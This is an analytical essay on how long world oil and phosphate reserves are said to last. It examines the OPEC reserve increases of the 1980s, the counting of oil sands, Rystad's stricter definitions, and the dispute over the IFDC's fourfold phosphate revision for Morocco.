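Since the 1920s, American oil reserves at any given time have equaled roughly 11 years of production. World reserves equal about 50 years of production, and people often claim that they have covered several decades of use throughout the past hundred years. Germans in the oil industry joke about an *Erdölkonstante*, or "oil constant", because the number of years left never seems to change.

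No single compiler covers the whole period, so checking the claim requires several. For 1950 and 1993, Porter used the *Oil & Gas Journal*, a trade journal that surveys governments and companies every year. Leonardo Maugeri, then an executive at the Italian oil company Eni, gave ratios for three more years in a *Science* article, which Resilience reposted as *Oil* (2004). The oil company BP compiled the best-known series, which runs from 1980 to 2020, according to Our World in Data (2025). *Peak Oil for Dummies* quotes BP's ratio for 2008, and Perkins (2016) quotes the one for 2015. Statista gives the 2020 figure.

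Oil & Gas Journal's *OGJ survey reveals increase in global oil & gas gas reserves* (2025) projected reserves of 1,773 billion barrels at the end of 2025 and production of 98.75 million barrels a day that year. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), whose members coordinate their oil production, counted 1,573 billion barrels for 2025 in its annual bulletin, according to BB.LV's *Oil Exists* (2026). In the same bulletin, OPEC reported production of 74.85 million barrels a day, according to SHANA's *61st Edition of OPEC's Annual Statistical Bulletin (ASB-2026) launched* (2026).

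| Year | World R/P (years) | Compiler |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 20 | Maugeri |
| 1950 | 22 to 24 | Oil & Gas Journal, in Porter |
| 1972 | 35 | Maugeri |
| 1993 | 45 | Oil & Gas Journal, in Porter |
| 2003 | about 40 | Maugeri |
| 2008 | 42 | BP |
| 2015 | 50.7 | BP |
| 2020 | 53.5 | BP |
| 2025 | about 49 | Oil & Gas Journal |
| 2025 | about 58 | OPEC |

The claim holds from about 1970, since every later figure in the table lies between 35 and 58 years. But the ratio was only about 20 years in the late 1940s and had more than doubled by 1993, even though production grew sixfold between 1950 and 1979. From 1950 to 1993 the industry added more than 1.6 trillion barrels to reserves and extracted about 650 billion, or about two and a half barrels added for each one extracted.

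No comparable series exists for the 1920s and 1930s. The closest substitute is a 1920 estimate by David White, the geologist who expected American production to peak within three years. White estimated that 35 billion barrels of oil remained worldwide. By the end of 1942, producers had extracted another 34 billion barrels, and a new estimate of what remained was 558 billion.

The two ratios for 2025 differ by more than eight years, and the journal has the lower ratio even though it reports larger reserves. OPEC divides crude oil reserves by crude oil production. The journal also counts natural gas liquids, light hydrocarbons that producers separate from gas, in its production figure and increasingly in its reserves. Mixing the two sources would be a mistake. Dividing OPEC's reserves by the journal's production would give 44 years, while dividing the journal's reserves by OPEC's production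 would give 65. The two reserve totals also aren't independent, because the journal takes its figures for OPEC members, which make up 70 percent of its world total, from OPEC's own bulletin.

### Where 3.2 trillion barrels came from

By the journal's figures, world reserves rose from 90 billion barrels in 1950 to 1,757 billion at the end of 2024. Rystad Energy's *Discovered, recoverable oil resources increased by 5 billion barrels despite production growth* gives total production since 1900 as 1,572 billion barrels. Subtracting Porter's figure of about 60 billion for production up to 1950 leaves about 1,510 billion produced since then. Additions to reserves since 1950 must therefore total about 3.2 trillion barrels.

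| Source of additions, 1950 to 2024 | Billion barrels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Increases reported by five OPEC members in the 1980s | about 240 | 7% |
| Canadian oil sands and Venezuelan extra-heavy oil | about 390 | 12% |
| Growth and discovery (the remainder) | about 2,550 | 80% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the other two, so it also includes the effects of smaller changes in definition, such as counting natural gas liquids. Even so, most of the additions must be real oil, because producers have since extracted 1.5 trillion barrels.

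Some of this was discovery. Early appraisals of the area around Kashagan, a giant field under the Kazakh part of the Caspian Sea, suggested 2 to 4 billion barrels. By February 2004, after at most ten wells, the official estimate was 13 billion. Much of the rest was reserve growth in known fields, the same process that kept American reserves from running out. Maugeri wrote that the world's average recovery factor had risen from about 22 percent in 1980 to 35 percent in 2004, and Porter calculated that each percentage point adds 60 to 80 billion barrels. Together, these figures would imply that better recovery alone added 800 billion to a trillion barrels. This calculation is probably too simple, since Porter also says that nobody has ever collected proper data on recovery outside the United States.

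Maugeri conceded that new discoveries were replacing only a quarter of what the world consumed. He said this was because the countries with the most oil had little reason to look for more. Saudi Arabia and Iraq had each left more than 50 discovered fields undeveloped.

### The OPEC increases of the 1980s

Between 1984 and 1988 five OPEC members raised their reported reserves by nearly 60 percent. Ali Hussain, who worked in OPEC's economics and finance department until 1986, lists the increases in Oil & Gas Journal's *Comment* (2005). In the table below, the figures for Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) come from *opec countries* (2009), an online summary, and those for Saudi Arabia come from *Saudi Arabia's independent audit of its oil and gas reserves dispels debate*, by Mills. The "before" figures for Iran and Iraq are Hussain's later totals minus the increases he lists.

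| Country | Year | Before (billion barrels) | After (billion barrels) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 1984 | 67 | 92 | 37% |
| UAE | 1986 | 33 | 97 | 194% |
| Iran | 1986 | 59 | 93 | 58% |
| Iraq | 1987 | 72 | 100 | 39% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1988 | 170 | 255 | 50% |
| Total | | 401 | 637 | 59% |

Compilers disagree about the details. They date Kuwait's increase anywhere from 1983 to 1985, and The Geography of Transport Systems' *Estimated Oil Reserves, Selected OPEC Countries, 1980-1991* shows Iraq's reserves doubling from 47 billion barrels. Porter puts the total Middle Eastern revision at about 300 billion barrels.

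The usual explanation for the increases is OPEC's quotas. In the 1980s OPEC began to limit how much each member could produce, and a member's limit depended partly on its reserves. The limits hurt members because demand for OPEC's oil had fallen from 31 million barrels a day to as little as 15.5 million in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Study Says OPEC Oil Production Capacity Declined 36% Since 1979*.

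If these five countries had shared their output strictly in proportion to reserves, Kuwait would have had 17 percent of it before 1984. Raising its own reserves figure would have increased its share to 22 percent, but once the other four had raised theirs too, Kuwait's share would have fallen to 14 percent. Such a rule would have given each country an incentive to raise its figure, because a country that reported cautiously would have lost share, however much oil it had.

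The pattern of the figures also looks suspicious. The increases were sudden and came without major new discoveries, while oil prices were falling, which should have reduced reserves if anything. The reported figures then stopped changing. Hussain found that Kuwait reported 96.5 billion barrels every year from 1991 to 2002 while producing 7.8 billion. Iran stayed at 92.9 billion barrels from 1986 to 1993 while producing 8.3 billion. These figures could be right only if each country added exactly as much oil to its reserves each year as it extracted.

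According to Mills, the producers say that the Western companies that used to run these fields had underestimated them, and that the new figures corrected this and allowed for exploration and better technology. The region was also relatively unexplored for somewhere so rich in oil. Oil & Gas Journal's *Untapped Reserves, World Demand Spur Production Expansion* credits OPEC members' heavy spending on exploration in the 1970s and early 1980s. It adds that more than 98 percent of the world's additions to reserves in the 1980s came from OPEC, a figure that could equally be used to support doubts about the increases.

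Later production is a partial test of whether the 1986 increase was real. By Hussain's figures, the UAE produced 13.9 billion barrels from 1987 to 2004, or about 0.8 billion a year. Even at that rate, it would have produced about 31 billion by the end of 2025, nearly exhausting the old figure of 33 billion. Yet its state oil company can produce 4.85 million barrels a day, or 1.8 billion a year, according to Zawya's *UAE oil reserves grow by 7bln barrels in 2025*. Either much of the 1986 increase was real, or the UAE has since found a great deal of oil.

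The same test is inconclusive for Saudi Arabia. The country has produced at most 4 billion barrels a year, so it cannot have used more than 120 billion in the 30 years after 1987, which is less than even the old reserves figure of 170 billion. An audit is better evidence. In January 2019 the government announced that the consultants DeGolyer and MacNaughton had put the oil reserves in the area run by its national company, Saudi Aramco, at 263.1 billion barrels. Zawya reports that the company's own figure was 260.9 billion.

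The consultants assessed only about 80 percent of the company's oil reservoirs. A letter published later with the prospectus for an Aramco bond covered only 162 billion barrels of crude, according to *Analyzing the DeGolyer MacNaughton audit of Saudi crude oil reserves*, by the investment firm Goehring & Rozencwajg. Mills also points out that a country with 75 years of reserves must be counting fields it will not develop for decades, and American rules would generally not let a company call that oil proved.

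The evidence best fits a mixture of two explanations. The old figures were probably too low, and competition over quotas probably explains why so many countries raised them at once and perhaps why some raised them too much. Even Colin Campbell, a geologist and the best-known critic of the revisions, accepted about 100 billion of the 300 billion barrels.

### Oil sands and the Orinoco

The third part of the increase came from oil that geologists had known about for decades. The *Oil & Gas Journal* listed Canada's reserves at about 5 billion barrels until December 2002, when it began to count the oil sands and raised the figure to about 180 billion. Venezuela similarly began to count the extra-heavy oil of the Orinoco region. Its reported reserves rose from 80 billion barrels in 2004 to 211 billion in 2009 and 303 billion by 2014, according to the *OPEC Annual Statistical Bulletin*, making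 them the largest in the world.

The increase in Venezuela alone equals 6.7 years of world production at the 2015 rate. BP's ratio rose by 8.7 years between 2008 and 2015.

Compilers treat the two deposits differently. The same digest puts all of North America at 66 billion barrels in 2022, which is too low to include Canada's oil sands. So OPEC's world total seems to include the Orinoco and exclude most of the oil sands, while the journal's includes both. This would explain most of the 200-billion-barrel gap between their totals for 2025.

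Both changes were more than bookkeeping, because this oil, like low-grade ore in a copper mine, becomes worth extracting when prices rise or methods improve. Canada already extracts it, and the journal expected record output from the oil sands in 2025. It is less certain how much of the reported oil companies will ever find worth producing. Rystad Energy, a Norwegian research firm that builds its own estimates field by field, expects high costs to keep most of the oil sands in the ground. The firm's *Global recoverable oil reserves hold steady at 1,536 billion barrels* (2024) puts Canada's recoverable oil at 122 billion barrels, compared with an official 170 billion. It puts OPEC members' oil at 657 billion barrels, little more than half of the 1,215 billion they report, and names Venezuela first among the countries that overstate their reserves.

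A reader who distrusted all of this could subtract both the 1980s increases and the heavy oil from the journal's 2025 total. That leaves about 1,150 billion barrels, or 32 years of production. The world ratio would still be several decades, but it would be slightly lower than in 1972 instead of much higher. (A determined skeptic would subtract still more, because the Gulf states' figures did not fall as they produced.)

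Michael Jefferson, a former chief economist at Shell, went further and thought that proved reserves could be overstated by up to half. Perkins compares his view with that of Spencer Dale, then BP's chief economist, who took the figures to show that reserves "appear to be going up over time" despite consumption. Dale's point is sound for the long run, but it doesn't answer Jefferson's concern about what the compilers had started to count.

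### Fifty years or fourteen

In August 2025 Rystad Energy reported that the world's proved oil reserves equal only 14 years of production. The low figure reflects Rystad's definition of proved reserves rather than a loss of oil. Rystad applies the industry's PRMS standard to every country, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Rystad* (2023). Its proved category is the cautious estimate for fields that are already producing or approved. In its 2024 analysis, the firm described this as the oil that would remain available if companies approved no new projects and stopped exploring.

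Rystad put world oil output in 2024 at 30.1 billion barrels, according to DieselNet's *Rystad* (2025). Fourteen years of output at that rate would be about 420 billion barrels.

| Count | What it includes | Billion barrels | Production a year (billion barrels) | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil & Gas Journal, 2025 | What each country reports as proved, including undeveloped fields, oil sands and the Orinoco | 1,773 | 36.0 | 49 |
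| Rystad Energy, proved | Cautious estimate for producing and approved projects | about 420 | 30.1 | 14 |
| Rystad Energy, all recoverable | Discovered oil plus an estimate for undiscovered fields | about 1,500 | 30.1 | 50 |

The first and last rows give almost the same number of years but measure different things. The journal's 49 years are meant as a cautious minimum that later discoveries will raise. Rystad's 50 years already include those discoveries, and the firm treats them as an upper limit. If Rystad is right, governments are reporting as proved about as much oil as the world will ever be able to extract.

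Mills notes that in 2016 Rystad credited Saudi Arabia with 212 billion barrels, of which it considered 70 billion proved. At the Saudi production rate of about 3.6 billion barrels a year, that is 19 years of proved oil, compared with 74 years using the official reserves figure.

Fourteen years is slightly more than the United States has had for most of a century under similarly strict rules, and about what one would expect if companies everywhere prove oil shortly before they need it. The 14 years alone cannot support the conclusion DieselNet draws from the count, that production is "on track for a massive shortfall within the next decade". A shortfall would depend on the amount of oil that companies move into the proved category in the meantime.

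Rystad's figures on replacement are more worrying. Explorers found 1.8 billion barrels in 2024, or 6 percent of what the world produced. Producers took out 30 billion barrels, yet the firm's estimate of all discovered, recoverable oil rose by 5 billion, so additions must have come to about 35 billion. New discoveries supplied about 5 percent of those additions. Much of the rest came from shale in Argentina and the United States, where drilling had shown that known formations held more than the firm had assumed. Rystad expects new conventional projects to replace less than 30 percent of production over the next five years.

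The wider total has been shrinking too. It was 1,903 billion barrels in 2020, according to JPT's *In This Scenario, Global Reserves Fall 9%, Climate Goals Are Met*, and about 1,500 billion in 2025. Five years of production account for roughly 150 billion of the difference. Most of the rest reflects lower expectations of future discoveries, which Rystad attributes to less exploration in new areas, disappointing shale projects outside the Americas and a doubling of offshore costs. Investors are wary of paying for exploration if electric cars may leave the oil unsold. An estimate of all recoverable oil therefore also depends on economics, and it can fall without new evidence that there is less oil in the ground.

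Production from 1,500 billion barrels would peak and then decline, rather than continue at today's rate for 50 years and stop. In Rystad Energy's 2024 analysis, if demand kept growing, output could rise to a peak of 120 million barrels a day around 2035, at prices far above $100 a barrel, and would then fall to 85 million by 2050. In the case that the firm considers more realistic, production peaks at 108 million in 2030 and drops to 55 million in 2050 because demand falls, and a third of the recoverable oil stays in the ground.

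### How fast the oil can flow

Depletion analysts, the geologists and engineers who forecast when oil production will peak, object to the ratio whichever definition of reserves it uses. Oil users need a steady daily supply, and the size of the reserves does not determine how quickly producers can extract them. Output can shrink every year while the ratio stays at 50, if reserves shrink at the same rate.

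American oil shale is an extreme case. Companies have to heat this rock to get oil, unlike the shale behind the recent boom. Jaffe, Medlock and Soligo (2011), in *The Status of World Oil Reserves*, quote a 2005 RAND Corporation study that gave a middle estimate of 800 billion barrels for what might be recoverable, enough to meet a quarter of American demand for more than 400 years. Yet RAND thought that even with rapid growth, production of one million barrels a day, a twentieth of American demand, was probably more than 20 years away.

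OPEC's experience in the 1980s supports this. While its members were announcing huge increases in reserves, their production capacity fell, by 36 percent from 1979 according to a study reported by the Los Angeles Times. In 2005 Hussain observed that Saudi Arabia, with more than 260 billion barrels of reported reserves, planned to raise its capacity only from 11 to 15 million barrels a day by 2020. Forecasters expected world demand to grow by 40 million barrels a day over 25 years.

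Critics point first to the analysts' record. M. King Hubbert, who had been right about the American peak, predicted in 1977 that world production would peak in 1995, according to a table of forecasts from the International Association for Energy Economics (IAEE). Campbell first put the peak in 1989, then within five years of 1995, and in 1998 he put it within the next decade. World crude production fell after 1979, when it was nearly 63 million barrels a day, but it recovered and averaged about 75 million in 2025.

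Maugeri argued that these forecasts failed because they treated the total amount of recoverable oil as fixed. In 1989 Campbell estimated that the world would produce 1,578 billion barrels in total, and by 2002 he had raised the estimate to 1,950 billion. The world had produced 1,572 billion by the end of 2024, so it passed his first estimate early in 2025 with production still rising. Reading the R/P ratio as a countdown is a similar mistake, although the analysts started with a larger stock and a more realistic production curve.

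Jaffe and colleagues give another reason to expect such failures. High prices fund new ways to produce oil, which can raise the flow as well as the stock. The price shocks of the 1970s made deepwater fields worth developing, and their output rose from almost nothing in the 1980s to 5 million barrels a day in 2009. High prices also push consumers toward other fuels and more efficient engines, which may reduce the flow the world needs.

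The forecasters can fairly answer that they were mostly predicting a peak in conventional oil, not in output from shale and oil sands. But Project Syndicate's *Has oil production peaked* describes a continuum from easy oil to extra-heavy oil, with the harder kinds becoming conventional as technology improves and prices rise. Refineries can use oil from shale or oil sands in place of conventional crude, so a peak in conventional oil alone need not cause a shortage if companies can develop the substitutes fast enough and consumers will pay for them.

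## Phosphate: the fourfold revision of 2010 and the dispute over it

Farmers have no substitute for phosphorus, one of the three nutrients that crops need in the largest amounts, along with nitrogen and potassium. Manufacturers can take nitrogen from the air, and the sea holds practically unlimited potassium, but phosphorus has no such source, as Scholz and Wellmer point out in *Comment on Recent revisions of phosphate rock reserves and resources*. Nearly all of the phosphorus in fertilizer comes from phosphate rock, of which the world used about 30 kilograms per person in 2011. Plants can take up very little phosphorus from the raw rock, so manufacturers usually treat the rock with sulfuric acid to make phosphoric acid, which they turn into fertilizer.

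Jasinski's *Mineral Resource of the Month* (2015) uses "phosphate rock" for both unprocessed ore and concentrate, the saleable product left after producers remove much of the waste. Concentrate usually contains about 30 percent phosphorus pentoxide (P2O5), which producers use as the measure of quality. In an example from Argus Media's *Phosphate Rock Resources & Reserves* (2023), a plant processes 100 tonnes of ore containing 20 tonnes of P2O5 and recovers 15 tonnes of it in 50 tonnes of concentrate. Mines report their production as concentrate, so dividing this deposit's ore by the mine's production would give an R/P ratio twice as high as it should be.

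### The peak phosphorus forecasts

People have worried about phosphate supplies for more than a century. According to Van Kauwenbergh's *World Phosphate Rock Reserves and Resources* (2010), American conservationists campaigned in the early 1900s for a ban on phosphate rock exports. In 1971 a workshop at the Institute of Ecology in Chicago concluded that known reserves might run out in 90 to 130 years. In 1993 Herring and Fantel, using US government data, calculated that reserves would last 50 years.

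Calculations of how long phosphate reserves will last usually use the US Geological Survey's annual *Mineral Commodity Summaries*. The 1996 edition gives world reserves of 11 billion tonnes and annual production of 137 million, a ratio of 80 years. By 2010 the Survey had raised its estimate of reserves to 16 billion tonnes. China's figure changed most in between, rising by 5.6 billion tonnes around the time the country joined the World Trade Organization and later falling back to 3.7 billion.

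Patrick Déry and Bart Anderson coined the term "peak phosphorus" in 2007. They applied Hubbert's bell-shaped curve, which he had used for American oil, to past phosphate production from the United States and the Pacific island of Nauru, and put the peak in 1989. World production had reached a high in 1987–88 and did not exceed it until 2008, which made a Peak in the past more plausible when they wrote.

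In 2009, Dana Cordell and two colleagues published the forecast that became famous. They assumed that the Survey's reserves, then about 15 billion tonnes, were all the phosphate left to mine, and fitted a bell curve of annual production whose area equalled past production plus those reserves. Production would peak in 2033 at 29 million tonnes of phosphorus a year, or about 220 million tonnes of rock, and then fall however much farmers needed.

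The date depended heavily on the reserves figure. Scholz and Wellmer's figures imply that mines had already produced roughly 8 billion tonnes. If 15 billion tonnes remained, production would reach its halfway point after another 3.5 billion, or about 18 years at 200 million tonnes a year. If 65 billion remained, reaching it would take more than 140 years at the same rate.

### How the IFDC reached 60 billion tonnes

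In September 2010 the International Fertilizer Development Center (IFDC), a research organization in Alabama, published a new estimate of world phosphate rock reserves: 60 billion tonnes. Its principal geologist, Steven Van Kauwenbergh, prepared the estimate from published documents with funding from the US Agency for International Development. He went through the main producing countries one by one and converted their reserves into tonnes of concentrate. He put world resources, measured as ore in the ground, at 290 billion tonnes.

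Morocco accounted for 51 billion of the 60 billion tonnes of reserves. Van Kauwenbergh started from volumes that the geologist Gharbi published in 1998 for three mining areas. Two are in Morocco, and the third, Bou Craa, is in Western Sahara, which Morocco has occupied since 1975. He assumed that a cubic meter of ore weighs two tonnes and that miners recover 95 percent of it. He then divided the result by the tonnes of ore needed to make one tonne of concentrate, and subtracted what the mines had produced since the mid-1980s.

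| Area | Volume (billion cubic meters) | Ore (billion tonnes) | Ore per tonne of concentrate | Reserves as concentrate (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khouribga | 37.4 | 74.7 | 1.8 for the upper beds, 3.3 for the rest | 28 |
| Ganntour | 30.8 | 61.5 | 1.7 for the easier ore, 3.3 for the rest | 22 |
| Bou Craa | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Total | 69.1 | 138.2 | | 51 |

At Khouribga, for example, 95 percent of the ore comes to 71 billion tonnes. The upper beds hold 36 percent of this and yield 14.2 billion tonnes of concentrate, while the rest yields 13.8 billion. Subtracting the 0.4 billion already produced leaves a little under 28 billion.

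Van Kauwenbergh counted a fourth area, Meskala, as a resource rather than a reserve because nobody had developed it. Including it brought Moroccan resources to about 170 billion tonnes of ore. He estimated that the country might hold 340 billion tonnes if the unexplored parts of the known fields resembled the explored parts.

The Survey's figure for Morocco had been 5.7 billion tonnes. Van Kauwenbergh's total for the rest of the world was about 9 billion, slightly less than the Survey's 10.3 billion, so Morocco accounts for the whole increase. In January 2011 the Survey raised its figure for Morocco to 50 billion tonnes and for the world to 65 billion, citing the IFDC report and information from OCP, Morocco's national phosphate company.

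| Estimate | World reserves (billion tonnes) | Morocco | R/P at 160 million tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, 2010 | 16 | 5.7 | 100 years |
| IFDC, September 2010 | 60 | 51 | 375 years |
| Survey, 2011 | 65 | 50 | 406 years |

Van Kauwenbergh wrote that reserves would last 300 to 400 years at current production, and that nothing indicated a peak in the next 20 to 25 years. At constant production, the revision nearly quadruples the time to exhaustion. If production grew 2 percent a year and nobody added to reserves, the revision would only roughly double that time, from 55 years to 107.

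He also listed serious weaknesses in the estimate. It was preliminary, and it largely counted as reserves what earlier publications had called reserves. He had no data on Moroccan mining costs and did not know whether all the rock was "truly producible at today's costs and prices".

In his report he treated reserves as a working inventory, as Adelman did with oil, but he did not reconcile this view with his estimate for Morocco. At OCP's present output, those reserves would last about 1,400 years, far longer than any company plans ahead.

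### The critique

In *Recent revisions of phosphate rock reserves and resources*, Edixhoven, Gupta and Savenije (2014) traced the figures back to their sources and concluded that the IFDC report "most likely presents an inflated picture of global reserves".

Part of their case concerned units. Van Kauwenbergh had converted reserves to concentrate, but the Survey's table mixed concentrate with ore. The difference is large in South Africa, where the ore is so poor that it takes nearly seven tonnes to make one tonne of concentrate. The Survey listed 1.5 billion tonnes of reserves there, and Van Kauwenbergh listed 0.23 billion. The Survey acknowledged in 2014 that it had some countries' reserves only as ore, but it did not name the countries.

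Other researchers then made larger mistakes with the new figures. One paper claimed that resources would extend the supply by two thousand years, a claim Greenpeace repeated. The figure apparently came from adding 290 billion tonnes of resources to 60 billion of reserves and dividing by yearly production of concentrate. But the resources were measured as ore, not concentrate, and already included the ore from which the reserves would be produced. In 2013 Van Kauwenbergh and several co-authors divided 300 billion tonnes of ore by a yearly 210 million tonnes of concentrate and reported that resources would last more than 1,400 years, although his own report had carefully distinguished ore from concentrate.

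The more damaging charge was that Van Kauwenbergh had relabeled Moroccan resources as reserves. Gharbi called the deposits reserves in 1998, but in a more detailed 1996 paper he had called them resources. OCP had also called them resources in its annual statements, one of which described them as ore of all qualities combined. In a 2006 book on African phosphate, Van Kauwenbergh himself had called Gharbi's wording "a rather loose use of the term" and suggested "resources" would have been better. He did not explain in his 2010 report why he had changed his mind.

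Morocco's proportions are also odd, because reserves are normally a small part of resources. Van Kauwenbergh counted 1.8 billion tonnes of reserves in the United States, out of 49 billion of resources, but in three of Morocco's four areas the reserve estimate was based on all the identified ore.

Drilling records support the charge. Under the Survey's guidelines for similar American deposits, rock should qualify as reserves only if the drill holes around it are no more than about 800 meters apart. Of the 85.5 billion cubic meters of ore that OCP reported in 2000, more than half (46.8 billion) was in areas with holes over 2,000 meters apart. Only 29.6 billion was in areas with holes less than 1,000 meters apart.

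Those 29.6 billion cubic meters weigh about 59 billion tonnes and, at Van Kauwenbergh's average rate of conversion, would yield about 22 billion tonnes of concentrate. This is close to the 20 billion tonnes of reserves that OCP itself reported in 1994 and 2007, though it is unclear whether OCP meant ore or concentrate. Adding 9 billion for other countries gives 31 billion tonnes, enough for about 190 years at 160 million tonnes a year. Even this total may be too high, because nobody has published evidence that all the closely drilled ore would be profitable to mine.

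Edixhoven and colleagues also found that English-language publications had understated Morocco's resources by half for almost two decades. The publications had reported OCP's figures as tonnes, but OCP's own statements gave them in cubic meters, and a cubic meter of the ore weighs about two tonnes. OCP's total was about 64 billion cubic meters, or 128 billion tonnes, in 1987 and 171 billion tonnes by 1995. Of the apparent rise from 64 to 171 billion tonnes, 64 billion came from correcting the unit and 43 billion from further exploration. Morocco's resources were therefore much larger than most readers had known, whatever share of them counts as reserves.

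### The reply

Roland Scholz and Friedrich-Wilhelm Wellmer, a former president of Germany's Federal Institute for Geosciences and Natural Resources, wrote a long reply. Neither was neutral. Scholz led an international phosphorus project with the IFDC's chief executive, and the critique had attacked a paper that Scholz and Wellmer published in 2013.

They agreed that the Survey mixes ore and concentrate, and calculated the effect on the world total. Of the 67 billion tonnes that the Survey reported in 2014, about 52 billion were in Morocco, the United States and Australia. They assumed that the remaining 15 billion were all ore with 20 percent P2O5, and that miners and processing plants together recover about two-thirds of the phosphate. On these assumptions it takes 2.3 tonnes of ore to make a tonne of concentrate, so 15 billion tonnes of ore would yield 6.5 billion tonnes of concentrate.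 With smaller corrections for Australia and for countries with poorer ore, the world total falls to 57.5 billion tonnes, about 14 percent below the Survey's.

The recount resolves the complaint about units for the world total. But it uses the figure of 50 billion tonnes for Morocco unchanged, so it can't test the disputed figure. It also cuts reserves outside Morocco from 17 billion tonnes to about 7.5 billion, or from 85 years of world consumption to fewer than 40.

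Scholz and Wellmer objected to the statement that the Moroccan estimate rested solely on Gharbi. The IFDC told them that it had also used several other publications and 35 years of its own research. They are right that "solely" was too strong, because Van Kauwenbergh used other sources for bed thickness and processing losses. But the volumes in his calculation are Gharbi's, so the correction does not remove the problem with Gharbi's wording.

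Scholz and Wellmer argued that no single drill-hole spacing suits every deposit. Phosphate lies in broad, fairly continuous beds, and a geologist who knows the area can judge how far to extrapolate. Australia's guidelines for coal, which forms similar beds, no longer recommend a fixed spacing. This is a fair argument against applying an American rule mechanically, and Edixhoven and colleagues had offered that rule only as a rough indication. However, Scholz and Wellmer also report that samples from a phosphate deposit have resembled one another over distances of up to 700 meters, well short of the 2,000 meters between holes in much of Morocco. They add that nobody would pay to drill the whole area closely. That is surely true and explains why the evidence is missing, but it doesn't make up for the lack of evidence.

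Their economic argument is better. Phosphate prices more than tripled around 2008, and reserves should rise when prices do. In Australia, where reporting rules are strict, the category that the Survey counts as reserves grew ninefold. The Survey's old criteria set a limit of $40 a tonne for reserves and $100 for a wider category, the reserve base. By 2010 rock was selling for $80 to $110, which could have turned much of the reserve base into reserves. But the reserve base in Morocco was only about 21 billion tonnes, so the price rise alone would have justified less than half of the new figure.

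Scholz and Wellmer went further and called the Moroccan figure an underestimate. They noted that it omits Meskala and the unexplored parts of the other fields, and that OCP had roughly estimated production costs for far more than 50 billion tonnes. OCP's estimate is relevant evidence, but the company did not publish the details, so outsiders have to trust the producer, as they did with OPEC's increases in the 1980s. The unexplored areas can't support a claim about reserves, because rock that no one has explored is at most an undiscovered resource. Some of it also lies as deep as 400 meters and in badly disturbed beds.

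The reply's most important point is that any reserves figure is the wrong input for a peak forecast. Cordell's group had used reserves as a substitute for all the phosphate that will ever be mined. A bell curve can work for a small, well-defined deposit such as Nauru's, where buyers take whatever the mine can produce, but nobody knows the equivalent total for the whole world. This objection would hold even if the estimate of Morocco's reserves were still 5.7 billion tonnes, and it applies equally to optimists who read "300 to 400 years" as a forecast.

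Prices also have a great deal of room to rise. At $200 a tonne, the phosphate rock for one person cost about $6 a year, compared with roughly $700 for energy. Scholz and Wellmer argued that the world economy could bear a tenfold increase to $60, which would make rock of much lower grade worth mining. They acknowledged that such an increase might make access to phosphorus more unequal. A per-person average also doesn't measure the burden on a farmer who has to buy fertilizer before the harvest.

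There are also limits to what high prices can make minable. Scholz and Wellmer suggested that a huge deposit in the western United States might add at least a thousand years of supply. Edixhoven and colleagues pointed out that about 70 percent of the deposit lies between 1,500 and 9,000 meters down, while the world's deepest mine reaches about 4,000 meters.

The critics therefore have the better case about the 2010 figure itself. Most of the increase in reserves came from reclassification, with some support from higher prices and from exploration that earlier tables had missed. But the rock exists, and much of it may well be profitable to mine when it is needed, so their opponents are more convincing about future supply.

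### Revisions since 2011

The same dispute over categories soon recurred in Iraq. In 2012 the Survey added 5.8 billion tonnes of Iraqi reserves, more than China and the United States had combined, and described them as a discovery. Iraqi geologists had reported most of this ore decades earlier. Within two years the Survey had cut the figure by 93 percent to 430 million tonnes, the ore at the country's only operating mine.

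Scholz and Wellmer explain that Iraq had classified its deposits under a Russian system that counts as reserves some material the Survey would count only as resources. When the Survey checked, only some of the fields met its standard. No rock had disappeared, as Scholz and Wellmer say. Their convincing explanation also shows that resources could enter the Survey's table as reserves, which the critics suspected had happened with Morocco.

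Syria's reserves followed a similar course. The Survey raised them from 100 million to 1.8 billion tonnes in 2011, close to what the Syrian producer called resources. By 2025 the figure had fallen to 250 million, the amount Van Kauwenbergh had estimated as concentrate in 2010. Morocco's figure has stayed at 50 billion tonnes for 15 years. This is less suspicious than the constant figures of some OPEC members, because mining over that period removed only about 1 percent of the total, too little to show in such a round number.

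Jasinski (2026), in *Phosphate Rock*, gives the Survey's latest estimates. The ratios below follow from them.

| Country | Reserves (million tonnes) | Production in 2025 (million tonnes) | R/P (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 50,000 | 36 | about 1,400 |
| China | 3,400 | 110 | 31 |
| Egypt | 2,800 | 5.5 | about 510 |
| Russia | 2,400 | 14 | about 170 |
| United States | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| Jordan | 820 | 12 | 68 |
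| World | 73,000 | 250 | 292 |

World reserves are 8 billion tonnes larger than in 2011, but production has risen from 160 to 250 million tonnes a year, so the ratio is more than a hundred years lower than the 406 years calculated above. Excluding Morocco, reserves are 23 billion tonnes, or 92 years of world production, and some of that is still ore.

A year earlier, *Phosphate Rock* (Jasinski, 2025) listed world reserves of 74 billion tonnes. The Survey then cut its figures for Australia, China and Jordan by a total of 780 million tonnes, about three times world mine production in 2025. The main table now lists Australia's reserves as 800 million tonnes, but according to a footnote, only 120 million tonnes meet the industry's reporting code.

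### The 2023 industry study

Van Kauwenbergh had called for a second, more thorough study by producers, governments and academics. The nearest equivalent was a 2023 review of almost 70 countries by the consultants Argus Media for the International Fertilizer Association. Six of the association's members, including OCP, paid for the work and so had an interest in the results.

Argus Media kept ore and concentrate apart and gave a range for each category.

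| Category | Ore (billion tonnes) | As concentrate (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | 342 (270 to 420) | not converted |
| Reserve base | 189 (148 to 211) | 97 (70 to 116) |
| Economic reserves | 83 (52 to 92) | 63 (36 to 71) |

The central estimate of reserves, 63 billion tonnes of concentrate, is close to Van Kauwenbergh's 60 billion. This is weak confirmation, because the consultants mostly added up what companies and governments had reported, and cited Scholz and Wellmer's reply as having settled the Moroccan question. Their low estimate, 36 billion tonnes, is little more than half the central one and not far above the 31 billion that closely drilled Moroccan ore would suggest.

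The consultants sided with the critics on one point. They classed the unexplored Moroccan rock, which they estimated at 100 to 200 billion tonnes, as speculative and left it out of their calculations. They did the same with a Norwegian deposit estimated at 70 billion tonnes. That ore probably contains only 1 or 2 percent P2O5, so even with no losses it would yield at most about 5 billion tonnes of ordinary concentrate.

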